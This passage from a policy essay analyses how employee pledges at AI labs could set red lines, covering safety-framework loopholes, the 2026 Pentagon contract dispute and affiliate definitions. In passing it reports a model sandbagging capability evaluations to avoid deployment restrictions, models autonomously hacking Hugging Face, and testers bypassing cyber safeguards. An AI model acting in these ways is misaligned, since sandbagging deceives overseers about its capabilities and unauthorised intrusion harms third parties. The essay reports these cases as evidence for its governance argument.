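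Employees who had tied a pledge to this rule would have faced the same argument. OpenAI's reading would probably pass the reasonableness test in the anti-avoidance clause suggested earlier, but Turner's stricter rule for ambiguous cases would have gone against the company. OpenAI also wrote the rule, so it could speak with authority about its purpose. Employees gain that authority if they write the purpose themselves.

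The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July reportedly worked on their own for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project asking where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. A lab can't keep using an excuse based on what its models can't do as they improve, but OpenAI had already relied on this one for five months.

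### OpenAI's Critical threshold

The Hugging Face attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had reached Critical, the level at which the framework requires the company to "halt further development". Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached it. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that it refers to exploits "of all severity levels", which might require more serious flaws than those the models had used. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this.

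OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability and was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

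On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. The company released the model two days later with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

This is better evidence against the pessimists than Anthropic's ASL-3 decision, because OpenAI interrupted training and slowed work on a valuable model while the evidence was still uncertain. But OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after the first announcement. The Hugging Face attack had also put it under heavy scrutiny, so the framework may not have been the main reason for its caution.

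Under the framework, the halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let the company resume development once it had described the safeguards in a document, before putting them in place. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and so before it had to apply the halt rule. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on August 18. While the company was replacing the rule, employees who had pledged to stop work if OpenAI broke its framework would have had to decide whether a partial pause counted as a halt.

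### Google's Deep Think update

Google's safety framework commits the company to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

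When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Google later said it had done further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which would mean people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited its predecessor's evaluation. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The comparison of scores may also exaggerate the improvement, because a mode that spends longer on each problem can score higher than the ordinary version of the same model.

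Google's first reply didn't settle the matter. Its framework requires evaluations after a material increase in performance, whether or not the underlying model is new.

### xAI's exemption for a coding model

xAI exempted its coding model from its 50% limit on lying because of what the model was for. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater when a model acts as an agent. The same exemption would be especially harmful in a pledge about AI research, because much of that research consists of programming.

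Gallagher also gives the later Grok 4.1 Thinking an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the threshold. The threshold limits lying, so the figure fits her account only if it measures dishonesty. If the model had been honest 49% of the time, it might have lied 51% of the time and broken the rule. Signers who put a test score in a pledge should say whether a higher number is better or worse.

### Anthropic's two documents

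Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as significantly thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy, including the one to pause, therefore stayed voluntary.

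Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from version 3.0 of its voluntary policy in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry and make it less safe overall, The Straits Times reports. According to Gallagher, Kaplan told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

This explains the repeal but not the separate document. A company that promises more than the law requires has an understandable reason to keep the extra promises out of its legal framework, since it could otherwise be fined for breaking promises its rivals never made. But keeping them separate also let Anthropic drop the pause without weakening its legal obligations.

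OpenAI likewise has both a *Frontier Governance Framework* and a Preparedness Framework. If a pledge mentioned only "the company's safety framework", a company with two such documents could choose the more convenient one.

### What each method would do to the sample pledge

The companies used four methods: interpretation, substitution, exemption and repeal. To compare their effects on the sample pledge, suppose that each model took more than 10^26 operations to train and that "deploys" means public release.

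| Case | Method | Effect on the sample pledge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Interpretation: reading a condition into an unclear rule | Not triggered, because outside evaluators had already reported |
| Google, Deep Think | Substitution: relying on the evaluations of an earlier model | Not triggered if signers accept that it was the same model and an outsider had reported on it |
| xAI, coding model | Exemption: excluding a class of models | Triggered if no outside evaluator had reported |
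| Anthropic, compliance framework | Substitution: using a thinner document for the law | No effect |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Repeal: removing the commitment | No effect |

The sample pledge is harder for a company to avoid by exempting a model or repealing a policy, because it covers every kind of model and doesn't depend on company policy. It is weaker if the company can choose what counts as "a model" or as a report on one.

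None of these companies was responding to an employee pledge, so the cases show which arguments companies will defend to journalists and watchdogs, but not which they would try on staff who had promised to walk out. The threat of a walkout might make a company more careful, or give it a stronger reason to look for an exemption.

### What the evaluator has to report on

GPT-5.3-Codex would have satisfied the sample pledge even though no one outside OpenAI set out to measure whether it could speed up AI research, which is the danger the signers care about. Irregular tested its hacking skills, Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage, the US center tested its cyber capabilities, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested its safeguards. The system card's evidence on speeding up AI research comes from two tests that OpenAI built from its own code and past research problems. A pledge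 should therefore name the question that the evaluator has to answer.

Irregular and Apollo both tested a "near-final" version of the model. Evaluators often have to test an unfinished version to be done before the release, but this leaves the company free to improve the model after the review. The evaluator should confirm that the released version is not significantly more capable than the one it tested.

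Testing time is a poor measure of a review's quality, though signers might also want to require a minimum number of hours. The British institute needed only about 10 hours of manual testing to find a way past the model's cyber safeguards, and its method worked on 78% of the test requests when it could try each one up to 200 times. Even a long review could miss a model's abilities if the model hides them. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its capabilities, and in some cases reasoned that this would help it avoid restrictions on its deployment.

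Who controls the review matters more. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI arranges outside evaluations of capabilities only when they are "available and feasible" and it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing. The company has since given outsiders a larger role. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes assessments inside the company by Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessment protocols cover scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

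Signers at OpenAI could use these assessors, but they should first check who controls publication and who sets the scope. If the company can block publication, the signers may never see a critical finding. If the company alone sets the scope, it can leave out AI research. The announced topics are alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so even a good report on all three might not answer the signers' question.

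### When an update needs a new report

The pledge uses the word "model" both to count training compute and to determine what the evaluator must report on, and a broad definition helps the signers only with the first. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes European Commission guidelines under which everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run belongs to the same model's lifecycle. Under that definition, a lab can't restart the compute count by renaming a model, but it can argue that the evaluator has already reported on an update because it is still the same model.

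To avoid this, the signers could write that a report covers only the version the evaluator tested. But labs change their models often, and fully reviewing every small correction would be impractical. METR's draft suggests light testing at several points, including after each later stage of training and before a model receives new tools, followed by a full assessment if the model's capabilities have changed materially.

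The signers would still have to define a material change. One example in OpenAI's framework is an update with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which might let a lab argue that it had expected the increase. A numerical threshold would leave less room for argument. The signers could require a new report if a version fails at least 25% fewer of the evaluator's AI research tasks than the last version reviewed.

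Counting failures works better than counting percentage points when a model is already good at a test. A model that improves from 95% to 99% gains only four points, but it fails a fifth as often. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Pro failed 68.9% of the time and the updated Deep Think failed 15.4% of the time, or 78% less often. Under a rule that counted failures on that test, Google would have needed a new report even if Deep Think ran on the old model.

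Each update has to be compared with the last version the evaluator reviewed, because a lab could otherwise avoid reporting by releasing a series of small updates. If each one removes 10% of the remaining failures, no single update reaches 25%, but ten of them remove 65%. Compared with the reviewed version, the first three updates together remove 27%, so the third needs a report.

A model can also appear to improve by chance. Suppose the reviewed version fails half the tasks on a 100-task test. If results on each task are independent, an unchanged model would appear to have improved by 25% about 4% of the time. With 400 tasks, this would happen less than once in 1,000 tries. Such a mistake needn't cause a walkout, since the company can wait for a new report before deploying the update.

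The signers could add these conditions to the pledge:

> A report counts only if the evaluator chose its own tests, was free to publish the results, and assessed whether the model could speed up AI research. The company must get a new report before deploying a version that fails at least 25% fewer of those tests than the version last reviewed. The evaluator will test each version with the tools and computing power the company plans to give that version.

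These conditions would burden the company more than the original pledge, because even a minor update would need some testing. They would also give the evaluator considerable power over the release schedule. A company might reasonably refuse to cooperate unless the evaluator promised to finish within a fixed time. The signers could accept a deadline, provided the time was counted only from when the evaluator had full access.

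### Copying the rule as it stood

Some employees will still prefer to use their company's framework, because it covers dangers that would be hard to define. They can protect a pledge from repeal by attaching the framework as it stood on a stated date. If Anthropic's employees had done this before version 3.0, the commitment to pause would have remained in their pledge after the company removed it from the policy.

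In the worked example, if the pledge is tied to whatever policy is current, the company loses almost nothing by deleting the trigger and gets the full payoff of 100 from going ahead. If the old text still applies, going ahead openly crosses the red line and has a payoff of −50.

Copying the text does not make it clearer. The argument over long-range autonomy began even though OpenAI had not changed the wording of its framework. The signers should therefore explain how they interpret any unclear clause and state that the company's later explanations will not change their promise.

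Signers who copy a company's rule would also copy any exceptions, such as the escape clause in Anthropic's old policy. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must admit that it is doing so, conclude that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Its leaders can also reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by examining what the framework demands and what it only encourages or allows. If the signers leave these exceptions in, the company may be able to do what they fear without breaking the copied rule.

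Signers may also no longer want to enforce an old rule. Anthropic employees who agreed with Karnofsky's rewrite, for example, would not want to walk out to defend the earlier version. A copied text can also lack improvements that the company makes later. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began to require automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning that gives its strongest models access to tools. The 2025 framework doesn't contain that rule. An expiry date, perhaps a year after signing, would make the employees decide again whether to keep the old text.

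### Treating a weaker rule as a trigger

Employees could go further and promise to act if the company weakens its framework, even before it deploys a model that the old rule would have stopped. This trigger would be easier to monitor than training compute because a company normally publishes a new version on a known date, and every signer can compare it with the old one.

It can be hard to say whether a new version is weaker. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework gave AI self-improvement its own category, but stopped covering the risk that models could manipulate people's political views. The company has also promised to make its condition about long-range autonomy explicit, which it would call a clarification and its critics would see as a retreat.

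A strict trigger could also discourage improvements. Suppose rewriting the framework is worth 5 to a company, but the signers have a 10% chance of mistaking the improvement for a weakening and walking out, a loss of 150. The expected loss of 15 exceeds the gain, so the company does better to leave an outdated rule alone. A company writing its first framework would have a reason to promise very little, because it could then never be accused of weakening the framework.

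For these reasons, a vote is a better response to an amendment than an automatic walkout. The old text would still protect the signers while they decided:

> This pledge refers to the company's safety framework as published on the date below, with its text attached. Later amendments and explanations do not change our promise. If the company publishes an amendment, the panel will decide within 14 days whether it weakens the framework. If it does, we will vote on whether to stop work.

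If the company shared a draft beforehand, the panel could also assess that, which would make a mistaken walkout less likely. A company that wanted to strengthen its rules would have little reason to refuse.

This wording would have applied to Anthropic's version 3.0, but not to the compliance framework it published for SB 53, because publishing a second document did not amend the first. Employees can prevent that substitution only by attaching the right document. If Anthropic's staff had attached the SB 53 framework, they would have preserved a thinner document that never contained a commitment to pause.

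## Moving the work to partners, affiliates and customers

The sample pledge applies to what "the company" does, so a lab could arrange for someone else to do it. A partner could sell or run the model. An affiliate could train and deploy it. Or a customer could do what the employees object to, under terms that don't forbid it.

The sample pledge covers partners fairly well. If a lab trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and hands it to a cloud company to sell, it has given a third party access, which is deployment even under the narrow definition in California's SB 53. Partners are a bigger problem when a red line concerns how people use a model, because the partner may sell it under looser rules than the lab's.

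An affiliate is harder to deal with. The pledge covers any model "trained with" more than 10^26 operations, whoever trained it, so a lab can't avoid the pledge by deploying a model that a sister company trained. But the sister company could also run the model, use it to design experiments, and send the lab the results. An unreviewed model would then speed up the lab's research without the lab ever deploying it.

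Moving the work to customers matters most for the military red lines, because an army, not the lab, would carry out the surveillance or fire the weapon.

### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. Wired reported in March 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had nevertheless experimented with the models in 2023 through Microsoft, which had a license to sell OpenAI's technology. Both companies told Wired that OpenAI's policy didn't apply to Microsoft's service, which had its own terms. Many OpenAI employees apparently hadn't known this.

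The Intercept had already reported part of the story in April 2024, when it described an October 2023 Microsoft presentation that suggested the Pentagon could use OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to help train battle management software. Microsoft called this a potential use, and OpenAI said it had played no part in the pitch. The presentation shows that Microsoft was offering the models to the military during the ban, but the claim that the Pentagon tried them depends on Wired's sources. Neither report shows that the military relied on the models in an operation at that time.

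OpenAI had licensed its models to Microsoft for ordinary commercial reasons, so this looks more like a gap in the policy than a scheme to get around it. Either way, an employee pledge to stop work "if OpenAI sells to the military" would not have been triggered, because Microsoft was the seller.

### How J.Crew moved its trademarks

Lenders have more experience than employees with companies that move things to affiliates. A loan agreement usually limits what the borrower can do with valuable assets, so that the lenders have something to claim if it can't repay. The limits bind the borrower and its "restricted" subsidiaries. The agreement may also allow "unrestricted" subsidiaries, which the limits don't cover, but cap how much the borrower can transfer to them.

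The clothing retailer J.Crew owed about $1.5 billion on such a loan in 2016, and its parent company had other debts coming due. That December J.Crew moved 72% of the rights in its US trademarks, which it valued at $250 million, beyond the lenders' reach. It did this in two steps:

- **To a restricted subsidiary in the Cayman Islands that had not guaranteed the loan.** One exception in the agreement allowed $150 million of such transfers, and a general exception allowed another $100 million.
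- **From there to an unrestricted subsidiary.** A further exception let the Cayman subsidiary pass on whatever it had received through investments of this kind, with no cap.

In 2017 the new owner of the trademarks used them to secure about $250 million of debt, which it issued to the parent company's creditors. J.Crew paid to license its own brand. Some lenders sued, but most accepted an amended loan in return for partial repayment. J.Crew filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

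Each exception had an ordinary business purpose, and the lenders' lawyers had agreed to all of them, but using them together caused the damage. A pledge could have the same weakness if, for example, it exempted both joint research projects and models that a partner had trained.

Lenders responded with clauses known as "J.Crew blockers", which typically bar a company from moving important intellectual property to unrestricted subsidiaries. In 2024 the software company Pluralsight moved intellectual property to a restricted subsidiary that had not guaranteed its loan, and the subsidiary then borrowed about $50 million from Pluralsight's owner, Vista. A blocker that mentioned only unrestricted subsidiaries would not have stopped this. Drafters who describe the kind of company that may not receive an asset always risk leaving one out, so it is safer to restrict the asset itself (for an AI lab,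 the model) wherever it goes.

Employees do have one advantage over J.Crew's lenders, who had already handed over their money. Signers can still withhold next month's work.

### DeepMind's 2014 promise

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they tried to restrict how its technology could be used. Lovely recounts that they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much, because Mark Zuckerberg wouldn't accept an independent ethics board. Google agreed that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology and that such a board would govern any artificial general intelligence the lab built. The board met once, in 2015. In 2017 the founders tried to break away from Google, but they stayed after it raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff.

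"DeepMind's technology" became harder to define after April 2023, when Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI group. The combined lab, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini models, and Google's cloud division sells them. In May 2024, about 200 of the lab's staff signed a letter urging Google to end its military contracts. In August, Time reported that Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, had told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of service. DeepMind could comply with the wording of that promise while Google's cloud division sold its models to an army.

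Since 2018, Google's own AI principles had ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed both limits on February 4, 2025. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law, and for developing AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Employees could have checked whether a contract was for a weapon, but they can't easily show that Google has weighed benefits and risks wrongly.

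Demis Hassabis, who had negotiated the 2014 promise, co-wrote the announcement. Lovely reports that when asked whether he had compromised to keep pursuing artificial general intelligence, Hassabis said no and pointed to "much bigger geopolitical uncertainties". He argued that the success of democratic values could no longer be taken for granted, so Google needed to work with governments. That is a serious reason to change one's mind, but the change also shows the risk of relying on a promise that only the company and its executives can enforce. The terms of the 2014 sale aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them are still in force.

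### The Pentagon's demand

The 2026 dispute over military AI is the closest thing to a real test of an employee red line. Staff at two companies publicly named two uses they would not accept, and their employers then signed contracts touching on both. Because the staff had not pledged to stop work, the dispute can test only the wording of a red line, not a threat to stop work.

Anthropic's limits already depended on other companies. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, through its partners' platforms since March 2025. The partners agreed to a usage policy that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026, the policy allowed many uses that were off limits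 to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations.

In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace these limits with a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If the company refused, he would either invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions or designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems.

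Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He didn't think Claude was reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself. On surveillance, he worried that AI could do things existing law had not been written to address, so a promise to act lawfully would offer little protection. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On February 26 he refused the demand, and the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

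The government's main objection was that a supplier shouldn't have a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This argument has some force for anyone who thinks elected governments should decide how to fight wars, including employees who dislike the present government's decisions.

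The courts have disagreed. On August 27, the San Francisco court struck down one supply chain designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause military operations to fail. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in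 three major cases since 2018.

### What the employees asked for

As Anthropic's deadline approached, staff at Google and OpenAI tried to stop their companies from accepting the Pentagon's terms. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* describes two letters. In one, more than 100 Google AI employees asked Jeff Dean to have Google draw the same two red lines as Anthropic. The other, "We Will Not Be Divided", began with about 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Lovely puts the later totals at nearly 1,000 from Google and more than 100 from OpenAI.

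The open letter asked leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon permission for those two uses. If that request had served as a trigger, it would have had a large gap, because a contract can permit all lawful uses, mention those two disapprovingly, and never expressly permit either. OpenAI and Google both signed contracts that a lawyer could defend on that ground.

The letter to Dean also asked for less than many of its signers wanted. According to a footnote reported by The New York Times, many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world but left this out of their request to improve their chances. If the letter had been a pledge, it would have allowed surveillance of foreigners.

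### OpenAI's contract

Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI was negotiating its own Pentagon contract with the safety limits Anthropic wanted. OpenAI reached a deal on February 27, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines. Two match the employees', and the third rules out high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" with added limits, which critics objected mostly repeated existing law.

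The contract bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons, but only where a law, a regulation or "Department policy" requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy itself, and its main directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban such weapons. The word "independently" leaves another gap, because a model that picks targets for a second system to attack might not be directing the weapon independently.

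OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by changing its rules. The published excerpts give a date for the weapons directive but not for "Department policy." As a technical safeguard, OpenAI supplies the model only through the cloud, and it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. That argument is reasonable for a drone that loses its radio link, but less convincing for a targeting system in a command center with a good connection.

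The surveillance clause changed within days. The first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to allow monitoring under some constraint, and it didn't mention data that an agency buys from brokers. Buying such data is generally legal, and Anthropic had worried most about this use. After an outcry, OpenAI and the Pentagon added on March 2 that the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans in the United States, including through commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

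The amendment closed the largest gap critics had identified but left smaller ones. The change is good evidence that public objections to specific words can work. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still excuse an agency that gathers information on Americans while looking for something else. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a lawyer might argue that it forbids nothing the law allows.

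OpenAI said it signed because it believes the military needs strong AI models, as potential adversaries are adopting them, and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the labs. It asked the government to offer every lab the same terms and opposed the designation of Anthropic. In an internal memo that the court describes, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost its place, and before the March amendment.

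### Google's contract

Google's deal, which became public at the end of April, permits "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that Google's AI isn't meant for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, and that the government "should not" use it for either unless humans properly oversee it. The contract gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

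In contracts, "should not" usually expresses a hope rather than the duty that "shall not" would impose. The experts Nolan interviewed thought the phrase set no enforceable limit. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thought OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance and Google's gave none. He added that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine that guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

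Google said that giving the military access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. By then, "industry-standard" meant terms like OpenAI's and xAI's. Each company that signed such terms made it easier for the next to call them normal. Google also had reason to fear that it would be treated as Anthropic had been if it refused.

Employees can't act on a trigger if they don't know that the company has met it, and Google didn't announce the contract to its staff. Alex Turner, who had spent two months trying to prevent it, learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a group on the messaging app Signal. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues still didn't know about the deal a week later, and that an internal memo on military partnerships hadn't acknowledged it.

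| | Anthropic's usage policy | OpenAI's contract, as amended | Google's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most national security uses | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | Mass surveillance of Americans prohibited | Intentional surveillance of Americans prohibited | "Should not" without human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | Prohibited where a rule requires human control | "Should not" without human oversight |
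| Company's power over safeguards | Can't see use or intervene | Runs its own filters in the cloud | Must adjust filters on request |

Anthropic's refusal kept its two limits in place, but the Pentagon's other suppliers had accepted lawful-use terms. A red line at one company can keep its employees' own work out of autonomous weapons, but keeping all AI out would take signers at every company the Pentagon could turn to. That is why the open letter addressed rival companies together.

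### Contract terms as the trigger

Employees will rarely find out what a customer does with a model on a classified network. Suppose signers promise to stop work if the military uses their company's model for mass surveillance. If they have a 5% chance of learning about such use and a 90% chance of walking out once they learn, the probability of a walkout, q, is 0.045. With B = 100, L = 150 and a = 10, as in the worked example, the company can expect to gain about 83 from selling the model on loose terms.

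Suppose instead that the trigger is the company entering a contract that doesn't prohibit that use. News of large contracts usually leaks, so the signers might have a 90% chance of learning about it. That would raise q to 0.81, and the company would lose about 32. Because the trigger is now their own company's action rather than the customer's secret one, the signers no longer have to prove that anyone misused the model.

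Around 600 Google employees drew an even simpler line in April, when they wrote to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse classified work altogether. Anyone who hears of a classified contract can tell that it crosses this line without reading its terms. But the line also rules out harmless classified work, such as translating documents or planning supply routes. Turner thought it was the wrong line, but he signed the letter because he preferred that line to having none.

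A trigger based on terms could read:

> We will stop work on any model the company supplies to a military or intelligence agency unless the contract bars the agency from using it for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and lets the company suspend access if the agency does so. If the company won't show us the relevant terms, we will assume they are missing.

Google's "should not" would fail this test. OpenAI's amended contract is a closer case, because it contains a real prohibition on surveillance and OpenAI says it can terminate if the Pentagon breaks the terms, but its weapons clause depends on rules that the Pentagon writes. Signers would need to define both uses, as Turner's framework does, or people would argue about what those words mean. The final sentence also assumes the worst of a company that may be legally barred from disclosing classified terms, so the signers might accept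 a summary from someone they trust who has a security clearance.

### Defining affiliates and control

To stop a lab from shifting work within a corporate group, a pledge can define "the company" to include its affiliates. SB 53 offers a model, defining an affiliate as a person that controls another, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, whether directly or through intermediaries. A pledge that copies this definition carelessly could lose the reference to direct control. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it would leave out a subsidiary that a lab owned directly.

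Both texts use the term "affiliate" to add up revenue. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so a lab can't avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a new subsidiary with no income. Neither definition makes the lab responsible for what the affiliate does. Signers want to respond to the affiliate's conduct, so a pledge has to make the lab responsible for it explicitly.

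SB 53 also doesn't define "control", and the closest relationships in the industry may not qualify. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company reorganized in October 2025, and Google held 14% of Anthropic, according to court filings from earlier that year. Neither stake would usually count as control. Signers could set a lower threshold, such as 20%, but that would cover Microsoft and not Google, and a partner could avoid it by holding 19%. Britain's deadlocked joint ventures exploited the same weakness in a definition of control.

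Following the model avoids some of these problems:

> "The company" includes its successors and any business that it controls, that controls it, or that shares a controlling owner with it, directly or indirectly. We will also treat anyone else's use of an unreviewed model as the company's own if the company supplied the model or arranged to receive the results.

A sister company that trains and runs the model would be covered because it shares an owner with the lab. A half-owned joint venture would be covered if the lab supplied the model or had arranged to receive the venture's research. The word "successors" matters because labs change their legal form, as xAI did when it became part of SpaceX, and a pledge that named only the old employer might lapse.

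The clause deliberately omits businesses that only buy computing power from a lab. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and if supplying chips were enough to trigger the clause, Google's employees might have to stop work because Anthropic had used an unreviewed model. The phrase "arranged to receive the results" could still cause mistaken walkouts, because a lab that buys training data from an outside firm may not know which models the firm used to write it. The signers should therefore require that the lab knew or chose not to ask.

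No definition of the red line can make an affiliate's employees join the walkout. Suppose a lab moves 40% of its capabilities work to a sister company where nobody has signed. A walkout at the lab then stops only the remaining 60%, and L might fall from 150 to 90. With L at 90, the company loses nothing by taking the detour, even if the signers are certain to walk out. The organizers would have to collect signatures at the affiliate too, ideally before the work moves there.

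### Terms that bind later users

A lab can use flow-down clauses, which require each partner to impose the lab's limits on its own customers, and each customer to pass them on in turn. If OpenAI had insisted on such a clause with Microsoft, its ban on military use would have applied to its models on Microsoft's cloud. The Project Maven letter, quoted in Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, made a narrower demand that covered Google's contractors but not its customers.

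Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon worked roughly as a flow-down clause should, since the partners that ran the platforms had agreed to the limits. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were purely contractual. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it couldn't alter it, shut it down, or see the department's prompts. By contrast, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. A technical limit binds a customer whatever the contract says, but it also blocks legitimate work. The government later cited the incident in its briefs against the company.

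A powerful customer can also refuse the terms and punish the lab for offering them. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In the model, let P be the penalty for holding to the red line. Staying back is then worth −P, and the company prefers the detour whenever q is below (B − a + P)/L. If P is 60, the limit rises from 0.6 to 1, and the threat of a walkout alone cannot deter the company. The appeals court's ruling makes such penalties more credible for any lab that sells to the military, at least until the full court decides whether to rehear the case. Anthropic held out anyway, so its leaders must have considered something the model leaves out, such as their principles or the loyalty of their staff.

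Legislation may not fill this gap. Like SB 53, the House draft excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Employees who object to a lawful government use therefore can't expect these laws to restrain it and have to rely on contracts.

### A right to audit

A contractual limit is more useful if someone can check whether the customer obeys it. OpenAI says it can do this itself, because its models run in a cloud where it operates and updates classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests), and because employees with security clearances work alongside the government. If this works as described, OpenAI has a way to check compliance that Anthropic lacked.

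Classifiers screen requests without information about their purpose. An analyst who asks a model to match two lists of names might be checking a payroll or building profiles of protesters. An auditor of one supplier also can't see what happens when the analyst copies the answer into another company's system. Employees with security clearances may understand the context better, but they can't tell uncleared colleagues what they have seen, and most of the people who would have signed a pledge don't have clearances.

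An outside auditor could publish only a verdict, without revealing any operation. Some of the necessary records already exist. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score that Anthropic can't read, and an auditor with a security clearance could review a sample of the prompts with the highest scores. The signers would promise to act if the auditor reported a violation, or if no verdict was published in a given year. The second condition matters because a customer with something to hide would be more likely to obstruct the audit than to let the auditor report a violation.

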